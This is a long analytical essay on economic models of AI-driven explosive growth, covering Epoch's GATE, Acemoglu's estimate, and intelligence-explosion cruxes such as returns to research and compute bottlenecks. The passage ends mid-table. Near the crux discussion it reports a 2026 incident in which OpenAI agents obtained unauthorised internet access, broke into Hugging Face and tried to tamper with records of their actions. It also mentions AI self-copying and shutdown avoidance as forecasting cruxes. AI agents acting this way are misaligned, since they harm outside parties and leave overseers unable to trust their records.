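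Stanford University created the Energy Modeling Forum in 1976. In each study, the forum ran several rival energy models on common assumptions to address one policy question, then published a report comparing the results and assessing how well each model suited the question. *Modeling for insights, not numbers* (Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney, 1982) describes the first seven studies, whose subjects included coal, world oil and the effect of energy shocks on the wider economy. Observers of energy policy had complained that large models were losing influence on important decisions because of a preoccupation with detailed projections. The paper therefore explains the main insight of each study in a framework much simpler than the models.

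Suppose, for example, that energy makes up 5% of an economy's costs and the energy supply suddenly halves. If the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else is 0.5, output falls by about 5%. If it is 0.1, output falls by about 31%. Two teams whose models each have hundreds of equations might disagree about the damage mainly because their models imply different values for this elasticity. Once they know that, they can look for evidence about it. The Forum devoted a whole study to a closely related number, which Huntington and colleagues list as the aggregate elasticity of energy demand.

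Huntington's *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights* later discussed how to organise such comparisons. An organiser can give every team the same baseline, so that any remaining differences come from the equations, or let each team choose its own, so that the results show what the team actually expects. Doing both shows how much of a gap between results comes from the baselines and how much from the equations.

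People are still tempted to read the output as a forecast. *The role of modeling in the energy transition* (Hennick, 2025) quotes the head of the US government's energy statistics agency, who advises readers of long-term projections, "Whatever you do, don't start believing the numbers."

### How GATE works

The dispute over AI and growth is at least as wide as those over energy. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), economists almost uniformly expect AI to affect growth by less than 3% a year, while people close to the AI industry expect a far larger effect, in some cases 30%. Growth of 30% a year is about ten times the recent world average, and economists usually call it explosive.

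Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, set out the case for explosive growth. The human workforce grows slowly, but investors can add AI workers as fast as they can buy chips. If workers, machines and ideas all increase together, doubling them more than doubles output, and growth speeds up. Automating many tasks within a few years would add a further jump.

Epoch AI built GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) so that economists and AI researchers could test their assumptions in one place. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes three modules, each feeding the next.

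The first converts money into effective compute by multiplying dollars by FLOP per dollar and by software efficiency, as Davidson did. Research spending raises both FLOP per dollar and software efficiency. Unlike better hardware, better software also improves chips already installed. Buying many chips at once drives up their price.

The second module turns effective compute into automation. It ranks tasks from easiest to hardest, and AI becomes able to do them in that order:

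*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × *g* / Δ

Here *f* is the share of tasks AI can do and *f*₀ is the share at the start. Δ, an idea taken from Davidson, is the gap in orders of magnitude between the compute at which further automation begins and the compute needed for full automation. *g* is how much of that gap developers have crossed. If *f*₀ is 10% and the gap is four orders of magnitude, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 22.5% of tasks. Developers can also get more from a model by letting it compute for longer. In one of the paper's examples, a hundredfold increase in the compute used to run a model has the same effect as a tenfold larger training run. The number of AI workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by the computing power one worker needs.

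The third module combines human and AI labour with equipment and with inputs in fixed supply, such as land. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy, divides output between consumption and investment to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Higher output pays for more compute, which automates more tasks.

With the model's default settings, the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Growth may exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who helped build the model, call 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

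GATE's documentation warns that the model's outputs depend on the chosen equations and parameters and are not Epoch AI's forecasts. It recommends using the model to study the general dynamics of automation and says its numbers are much less reliable. Some results may be errors by the program that searches for the planner's best choices. Users can check for these errors by changing a setting slightly and seeing whether the result jumps.

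The distinction between dynamics and numbers is reasonable but hard to maintain. Potlogea and Ho's main qualitative finding is that growth accelerates a great deal well before full automation. "A great deal" and "well before" are quantitative claims, and they come from the same equations that produced the 23% figure for 2027.

### Objections from both directions

The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss GATE in a podcast episode, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. Both put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell points out that output would have to rise by that much on average across every kind of work, including mining ore by hand. He adds that growth this fast would be easiest to reach as a recovery, after much of the economy had been destroyed in 2026.

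They also object to GATE's equations. The model uses one elasticity of substitution for every pair of tasks, so it treats trimming hedges and driving a bus as just as easy to substitute for each other as washing hair and cutting it. Fradkin admits that macroeconomists routinely make this assumption, but GATE's results depend on it. He also calls the assumed relation between compute and automation "kind of made up".

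The economist Ben Golub, in one of the reviews that Epoch AI published, praises the model and says that writing down equations gives people "a starting point to argue about". His main reservation is that the elasticity never changes, when AI that does routine work may make experienced employees more valuable today and later replace or supervise them. He also wants Epoch to add taxes and subsidies on investment to the model and to discuss more fully the effects of leaving out new tasks for people.

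Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, thinks GATE is far too cautious. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he argues that its assumptions in effect ignore AI that is faster or better than people at research. The model's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his median expectation. He thought no settings would reproduce his view, but he was unsure because the website had problems.

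Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by adding three optional features: AI developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who can't change tasks. With all three switched on, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive near full automation. They left these features out of the default run because adding bottlenecks until the results look plausible would fit the model to the answer they expected.

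Potlogea and Ho conclude that people should be moderately confident in large accelerations, partly because critics attack GATE from both sides. This is a weak reason, because the model may both overstate how fast people will adopt AI and understate what AI could do once they have. Both sets of critics would then be right, and the model's two errors need not cancel. The investment figure is a clearer reason for caution. Even when investors are uncertain, the model's planner spends about 15% of world output on AI in the first year, far more than actual spending. Potlogea and Ho take this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see.

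### One formula, two answers

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached almost the opposite conclusion with a single line of arithmetic. He estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

productivity gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour share

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in the same year, 2024, and got an answer ten times as large. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the inputs to both estimates. Because the formula is the product of its inputs, taking logarithms shows how much each one contributes to the gap.

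| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed tasks, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 47% |
| Exposed tasks worth automating | 23% | 50% | 33% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 17% |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure | 53.5% | 57% | 3% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

A shared model is most useful when it shows which inputs cause a disagreement, as it does here. Four-fifths of the disagreement comes from two inputs: which tasks AI can affect, and how many of those are worth automating. Evidence from firms can narrow the disagreement about both, while arguing about the labour share would do little to resolve it.

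The same method can't explain the gap between Acemoglu and GATE. If AI affects every task, automating all of them is worthwhile and the cost of each falls to zero, the formula with Acemoglu's labour share gives a total gain of 53.5%, or about 4.4% a year over ten years. The formula is an approximation for modest changes, so explosive growth is outside its range whatever the inputs. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the gap between Acemoglu and more bullish economists to three questions: which jobs AI can automate, how much friction holds it back, and whether it can automate innovation. The formula has inputs for the first two questions but none for automated innovation.

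### Explosive capabilities, 4% growth

Other sceptics of explosive growth expect far more from AI than Acemoglu does. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun and will continue. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies.

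They recommend thinking about how much richer people will be before working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that becomes ten times as large in 15 years grows by 16.6% a year, and at that rate it would be a hundred times as large after 30.

Moll and Imas don't claim that economic theory rules out double-digit growth. An ordinary textbook model can produce an explosion once machines replace labour. Their argument is that such models assume five things, all of which would have to hold in practice:

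- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates, rather than on personal services or goods that need scarce materials.
- Someone can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, and technology advances explosively.

A long list of necessary conditions makes an outcome look improbable, so it helps to check whether each one is necessary. The fifth condition is not necessary in GATE, which leaves out all progress in technologies other than AI and still reaches 23% growth. It is also not necessary in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, where growth reaches 15% with almost no help from faster research. Both models instead assume that AI itself improves quickly, which Moll and Imas already accept. They therefore disagree with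 GATE mostly about the first three conditions.

Moll and Imas write that they are "not making a forecast", but calling an outcome extremely unlikely is a forecast. So is the bet they describe, that growth in US output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), the bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from Benzell's ruined economy wouldn't count. They could still win the bet if growth reached 12% in some year, even though that would contradict their essay.

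### Where the estimates part

| Assumption | Acemoglu | Moll and Imas | GATE, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected | About 5% of GDP within ten years | Very many, but messy and physical work resists | All, given enough compute |
| Bottlenecks | Not modelled separately | Strong, as spending shifts to what AI can't make | Moderate, and equal for every pair of tasks |
| Investment and adoption | A fixed gain spread over ten years | Slow, and limited by demand | A quarter of world output at once, with no delay in adoption |
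| Output measured | US productivity | GDP, which may miss some benefits | World output |

The bottleneck and adoption rows interact. Davidson's upper limit on the boost from automating a share *x* of tasks, which leaves equipment aside, is one case of a general formula, where σ is the elasticity of substitution:

1 / (1 − *x*)^(1 / (1 − σ))

In GATE, the elasticity σ is about 0.61, slightly below Davidson's best guess. Automating 30% of tasks then multiplies output by up to 2.5. With σ at zero, where bottlenecks are strongest, the limit is 1.43. If the automation happens within a year, output grows by 43% even at the lower limit. If it takes ten years, growth is 9.5% a year at the higher limit and 3.6% at the lower. Bottlenecks slowed growth in GATE less than Potlogea and Ho expected, probably in large part because automation happens quickly.

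Bottlenecks matter much more when automation is nearly complete. At 90% automation, output can rise at most tenfold with an elasticity of zero and about 350-fold with GATE's elasticity. Charles Jones of Stanford calls the slow tasks "weak links". He observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

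Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, tried to measure such effects from several decades of US data. In their March draft, they found that machines had improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks, so most of the benefit of automation came from giving tasks to machines that kept improving. In one projection from the draft, reported by Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output is only 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. Under other assumptions, the same model gives growth above 20%.

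Investment can matter as much. In an automation model by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, annual growth is either 11.7% or 2.2% depending on how saving responds, according to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026). GATE has a planner who saves the optimal amount and, in the default run, knows how much compute full automation will require. Real investors don't know how much it will require, or whether a rival or a tax will take their profits.

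Measurement is the least discussed row. GDP growth is roughly an average of the growth in each product, weighted by what people spend on it. Suppose every existing product grows by 30% a year. Then a new product appears that people choose to spend 80% of their income on, and its output grows by 2% a year. Measured growth drops to 7.6%, even though everyone could have kept buying the old products and prefers the new one. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* makes the general point that a change can leave everyone much better off and still slow GDP growth. A forecaster who expects abundance and one who expects 5% growth could therefore both be right.

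How statisticians adjust for quality can also move the figure the other way. The newsletter *Import AI 459* quotes a preliminary estimate that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025 and was growing by 2,600% a year after adjustment for quality. The sector is less than 1% of the US economy, but weighting that growth rate by the sector's share would add around 20 percentage points to GDP growth. Official statistics show no such increase, because falling prices have kept AI revenue growth moderate. A bet on explosive growth therefore needs to specify which price index it uses.

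### What a common model can hide

The MIT Stone Center later added the inputs of Korinek and colleagues to its comparison but had to explain that the categories don't match, so the same number can mean different things. Acemoglu's second input is the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate, while theirs is the share that people actually do with AI. His third input is a percentage saving, while theirs is a logarithm, so 0.45 means that costs fall by 45% in his case and by 36% in theirs.

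A deeper problem is that a "task" can be something nobody would do without automation. Fradkin points out that software now produces his podcast's transcripts, but without the software there would probably be no transcripts. Automating them saved nobody any work. A model that counts transcription as a share of existing labour assumes that automation replaces work people already do, and users who disagree with that assumption can't express their disagreement by adjusting the model's sliders.

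The people who write a model's equations also decide which views count as extreme. Acemoglu's formula can't express explosive growth, and under GATE's defaults, enough time and money will bring full automation. Greenblatt couldn't express his own view with GATE's settings, and Potlogea and Ho confirm that in their model, AI could improve its own software very rapidly only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000% a year. Coey has the same complaint about Jones and Tonetti's model, which has one stock of ideas for the whole economy and so can't show AI research speeding itself up or companies aiming research at the worst bottlenecks. Coey admits that adding these features would be far harder than proposing them.

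People who understand exactly where they disagree may still not change their minds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 forecasters with strong records and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The medians were 5% and 25%. After the groups had read each other's arguments, with rewards for predicting what the other side would say, the forecasters' median fell to 2.5% and the experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours each learning to summarise the opposing case to its supporters' satisfaction, and their forecasts didn't converge either. The explanation given in Asterisk is that the arguments are weak, so people rely on starting beliefs formed over a lifetime, and a growth model that can produce either answer gives them little reason to change. Participants exchanged arguments rather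 than comparing results within a common model, so these studies don't show that an Energy Modeling Forum for AI would fail, but they do suggest that it should aim to locate disagreements rather than end them.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project covered more of people's starting beliefs. Its 2022 report, by Sam Clarke, Ben Cottier and colleagues, maps hypotheses about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, with arrows showing which hypotheses affect others. The map grew out of a diagram of key disagreements that Cottier had drawn with Rohin Shah. One part covers takeoff, including whether AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate and whether progress will come in a sudden jump. Another covers the analogies people reason from, such as the evolution of the human brain. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy because human intelligence transformed the planet can find that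 reason on the map, but GATE has no input for it.

A software version of the map can combine probabilities, but users have to supply a probability for each hypothesis given the ones that lead to it. Few people have thought about most of those combinations, and the map has no production function to check whether their answers are consistent. The map can show that two people disagree about bottlenecks, but an equation is needed to work out that raising an elasticity from zero to 0.6 increases annual growth from 3.6% to 9.5%.

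## Finding cruxes: would automated AI research speed itself up?

Many disputes about explosive growth start from a narrower disagreement about AI research. If AI systems did all of that research, progress might keep getting faster, or it might jump once and then slow down as good ideas ran out. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outthink any person could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) objects that it may not follow, because each improvement can be harder to find than the last.

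A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's conclusion in a dispute. Good's argument has no quantities, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. A short equation replaces the argument with a comparison between two numbers that researchers can try to measure.

### The acceleration condition

Most papers on the subject borrow an equation that Charles Jones used in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

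dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, which researchers usually measure by algorithmic efficiency. The left-hand side is the speed at which *A* rises. *E* is research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how fast and good they are. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is one, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is below one, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

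Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

If a company keeps the same human staff, *E* stays constant while *A* rises, so growth slows. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *E* gives:

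growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β)

Progress therefore accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this with the ratio *r* = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before if *r* is above one, and more time if *r* is below one.

Automation could also cause a large one-off jump in progress, whatever the value of *r*. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, per day. An AI system working on research problems uses about 500,000 tokens to do what takes a person a day. Once AI can match expert researchers using no more computing power than it needs today, OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million of them, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands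 that leading companies now employ. If *r* is below one, that workforce would produce a burst of progress that then fades.

### Is *r* above one?

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Tadepalli collects several results, including two from Ho and Whitfill.

| Software studied | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
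|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| AI on fixed tasks, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Four of the five central estimates are above one, but only one of the ranges excludes values below one. The evidence therefore leans towards acceleration but does not establish it.

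Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took four and a half months, software progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

The value of λ is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. Other versions of the model assume λ is at most one. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting people who had published papers in each field, so λ would come out too high if real effort grew faster than that count. With λ at one and β still at 1.01, *r* is just below one and progress no longer accelerates. If both exponents are half as large as estimated, *r* doesn't change and progress still accelerates, but by the same calculation the tenfold speed-up takes about 32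 months, because the pace of acceleration depends on the difference between the exponents.

Chan and colleagues list other possible errors in estimates of *r*. Some past software gains may have depended on rapidly growing compute, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, which would make them too low. And they generally measure reductions in the compute needed to train a model, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run one.

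### Can researchers do without more compute?

The derivation so far leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments. If hardware is fixed, a million new researchers would have to share the same chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute.

Suppose that both count equally today and the elasticity is 0.5. Setting current labour *L* and current research compute *C* to one, total research effort is:

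E = 2 / (1/L + 1/C)

Doubling labour raises effort to 1.33, and ten times the labour raises it to 1.82. As labour grows without limit, 1/*L* falls towards zero and effort approaches 2. A company with an infinite supply of brilliant AI researchers would have only twice the research effort it has now, and progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

That ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity σ. With equal weights it is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 2 when σ is 0.5 but 32 when σ is 0.83. Davidson considers the second case in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) and puts the limit at about 30 times today's pace. He also quotes Epoch AI acknowledging that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

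Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what the elasticity does to the acceleration condition:

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Progress keeps accelerating if |
|---|---|
| Above one | λ > β |
| Exactly one | labour's weight × λ > β |
| Below one | β < 0 |

The last condition means that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. A fixed human staff would then be enough to produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The condition in the middle row is also hard to meet. With equal weights and the averages that Chan and colleagues use, its left side is 0.70 and its right side is 1.01, so progress would slow.

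### One dataset, two elasticities

Whitfill and Wu then tried to measure the elasticity from what AI companies buy. Computation has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two are probably easy to substitute. The relation they fitted is:

log(compute / staff) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

Twenty-seven yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024, give an estimated elasticity of 2.58. At that value, compute wouldn't hold back automated research.

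They also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The results diverge because the price of the second input fell in the first version and rose in the second. A single operation became cheaper, but a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive relative to a salary, because training runs grew faster than the price of an operation fell. Meanwhile, companies spent a rising share of their money on compute. In the first version, they were buying more of an input as it became cheaper, as people do with substitutes. In the second, the input took up more of their spending as its price rose, which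 suggests they couldn't do without it.

The data are weakest where the two versions differ. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore assumes that the number of possible frontier-sized experiments never changed. It also controls for training compute, which leaves only changes in headcount for the wage and price data to explain. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. Josh You, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, estimates that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs, a ratio of nine to one, where Whitfill and Wu assumed one to three.

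One argument against a low elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is historical. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and if the two were strong complements, one of them should have become a hard limit long ago. This argument is much weaker if the relevant input is the number of frontier-sized experiments, which may have changed little.

The dispute therefore depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Better algorithms don't remove the problem, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training runs by the same factor. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at larger scales, but developers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve the extrapolation.

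### What the 2026 papers make decisive

Several papers from 2026 keep the basic condition but emphasize different numbers. Better software can mean more AI researchers or more capable ones. Chan and colleagues treat the two cases separately and find that effort rises in proportion to *A* in both. For capability, they have to assume that a gain in training efficiency is worth a proportional increase in the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

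Tadepalli rejects that exchange because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore requires returns above one for efficiency and capability separately. Efficiency barely passes. In logarithms, it has grown by 0.92 a year while research labour grew by 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. Capability has a central estimate of 3.45, largely because each doubling of time horizons automates about 60% of the research work still left to people, judging by the lengths of METR's test tasks. Because efficiency is much closer to the threshold, its rate dominated Tadepalli's sensitivity analysis.

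Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself, without assuming full automation. They multiply three quantities:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the first at one, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5 when they measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The condition therefore holds if one more point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and the gain seems to be rising.

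Changing one input can reverse that conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency across the whole development process grows tenfold a year. Using that estimate instead of threefold growth raises the first quantity to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would already exceed it.

They add that an acceleration might be brief or narrow. AI helps most with tasks where it can easily check its results, such as making code run faster. But code already running at half its maximum speed can only become twice as fast, and other parts of the research process would then limit progress.

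*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds other sources of feedback, so software research doesn't have to meet the condition alone. Research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In a simplified version that Cunningham and colleagues derive, the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop of 0.8 would fail by itself but succeed if revenue spent on chips and data contributed another 0.3. In one of Davidson and colleagues' simulations, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere make growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough, so the speed of automation is a crux.

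Infinite growth is a sign that an equation no longer applies. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) examines where it comes from. The equations treat feedback as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. Ord calls the time each step takes the generation time. If the first step takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many steps fit into four years. If no step can take less than three months, at most four fit into a year, and software quality stays finite however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. Ord considers this the default outcome, since generation times are very unlikely to shrink to zero.

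The time it takes to train a new generation of models is another reason to doubt the 17-month calculation. In that calculation, the third doubling takes about two and a half months and the ninth about 16 days, but the largest training runs can take three months or more. To keep that pace, developers would need to get several doublings from each new model or find ways to improve models without retraining them from scratch.

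| Paper | Decisive quantity | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Returns to research effort | 1.2 to 1.9 in three fields |
| Tadepalli | Growth in efficiency relative to research labour | 1.07, where 1 is needed |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Research gain from one more point of capability | 9%, where 15% is needed |
| Davidson and colleagues | Combined strength of the loops and speed of automation | Simulation only |
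| Ord | Generation time | Training runs of three months or more |

All five agree that automating AI research wouldn't by itself guarantee an explosion. These findings aren't independent, because all five start from Jones's equation or a close relative, though Ord does so to criticise it. Davidson, Halperin, Whitfill and Wu also each worked on more than one of the studies discussed here. If research by millions of AI systems doesn't follow an equation that economists tested on growth of a few per cent a year, most of these estimates will be wrong for the same reason.

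### From the crux to an experiment

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise, and that experiments are now the best way to improve it. Cunningham, Whitfill and colleagues later listed three ways to measure the trade-off between labour and compute. A company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, which would be expensive. It could run the same experiment with AI labour instead of people. Or it could ask managers how much faster they would progress with double the researchers, double the compute, or double both.

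In September 2026 all three were still on their list of data to collect, and the existing evidence they cited was Whitfill and Wu's inconclusive regression. The model can at least show which of the three would be worth running. With equal weights, research effort would rise by these factors:

| Change | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the labour | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.47 |
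| Ten times the labour | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.6 |
| Twice the labour and compute | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The survey would probably not determine the elasticity, because no manager can reliably tell a 33% improvement from a 47% one. Its question about doubling both inputs is more useful for estimating λ. An experiment with ten times the labour would separate the rival values clearly. AI agents make such an experiment feasible, since a company can run ten times as many agents far more easily than it can hire ten times as many people. But the result would apply to today's agents, which may waste more experiments than good researchers would.

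One experiment bears on whether small tests are informative. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language-model designs with and without certain innovations, then extrapolated the results to frontier scale. By Tadepalli's account, they could explain a gain in training efficiency of about 6,900 times between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scales supplied a factor of 2,700, leaving about 2.6 for everything else. A researcher who judged those changes by their benefit in small models would have missed most of their value, which supports the pessimistic view of compute. But the team calculated the large-scale benefit by extrapolating from smaller runs. If the calculation is right, researchers can learn a good deal from such runs about how a technique will scale.

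Companies could supply some of the missing numbers without any experiments. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both want them to disclose how they divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the last of these. In one version of their model, the research gain from a point of capability is the share of spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. If that number is 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold, and if it is 0.15, even the whole budget would fall just short. The share is changing quickly. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that the part of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

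### Do cruxes bring people together?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its adversarial collaboration on AI risk, published in 2024. The 22 participants who learned to summarise each other's arguments also searched for cruxes, which were questions that would be answered by 2030 and would move their estimates as much as possible. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong records, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at a median of 0.12%. The concerned group, all specialists, put it at 20%.

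One of the best cruxes they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. By the participants' own forecasts, learning the answer would close about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

Part of the reason is that a sceptic who starts at 0.12% and becomes ten times more worried is still only at 1.2%, so almost all the convergence would have to come from the concerned group. But AI still lacking some dangerous ability in 2030 would be only weak evidence about the 70 years after that.

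The groups were much closer on a longer timescale. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Those outcomes are broader than the ones in the first question, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the contrast suggests that much of the dispute was about how fast AI would change the world, which *r* and the elasticity between labour and compute are supposed to help determine.

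Events can also come close to a crux without resolving it. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests. Instead, they coordinated, obtained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. A concerned participant could reasonably count this as a large step towards a yes answer. A sceptic could reply that the question also requires AI to copy itself and avoid being shut down.

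People are more likely to reach agreement on the elasticity between labour and compute, because those arguing about it mostly accept the same equation. If ten times the AI labour multiplied research effort by 1.8, someone who had predicted 4.6 would have to give up the prediction or explain what was wrong with the test. But someone who doubts that AI will ever do all of the research could accept either result without changing their mind.

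## Noticing surprise: checking a model against events as they arrive

If the makers of a takeoff model write down what they expect along the way, they can compare those intermediate predictions with the real figures long before the end date. A large mismatch is a reason to change their minds, just as a wrong prediction about an experiment with ten times the AI labour would be.

Ryan Greenblatt wanted this kind of commitment from Anthropic, which had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but wishes it had also said what it expected to happen before then. The AI Futures Project has gone further than most by publishing its model, inputs and revisions. In November 2026, an outside estimate was far from what the project had expected based on its model.

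### From coding to research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides progress into three stages. The first ends with the automated coder (AC), which can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The second ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which makes the company's human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself until it far exceeds people at almost everything.

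The developers originally modeled the first stage by extrapolating METR's time horizons to a threshold, as in the *AI 2027* model. They also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI's help with the research.

The second stage depends on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but computing power limits how many it can run, so further gains in coding matter less and less. Better taste makes each experiment more useful. In the third stage, better taste alone can keep progress accelerating if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

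By August 2026 the developers were less happy with time horizons, partly because nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an AC, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the compute an AC requires. One extrapolates coding uplift, much as Kokotajlo did in his 21-month estimate. The other combines a guess at what a company would earn on reaching AC with the trend in revenue, which had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

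They gave coding uplift the most weight because they had a clearer idea of what its value would be at AC. But they acknowledged that time horizons are easier to measure, so they had moved towards a more relevant quantity with poorer data.

### Four revisions in a year

| Update | Change in dates | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC three to five years later than in the *AI 2027* model | Changes to the modelling |
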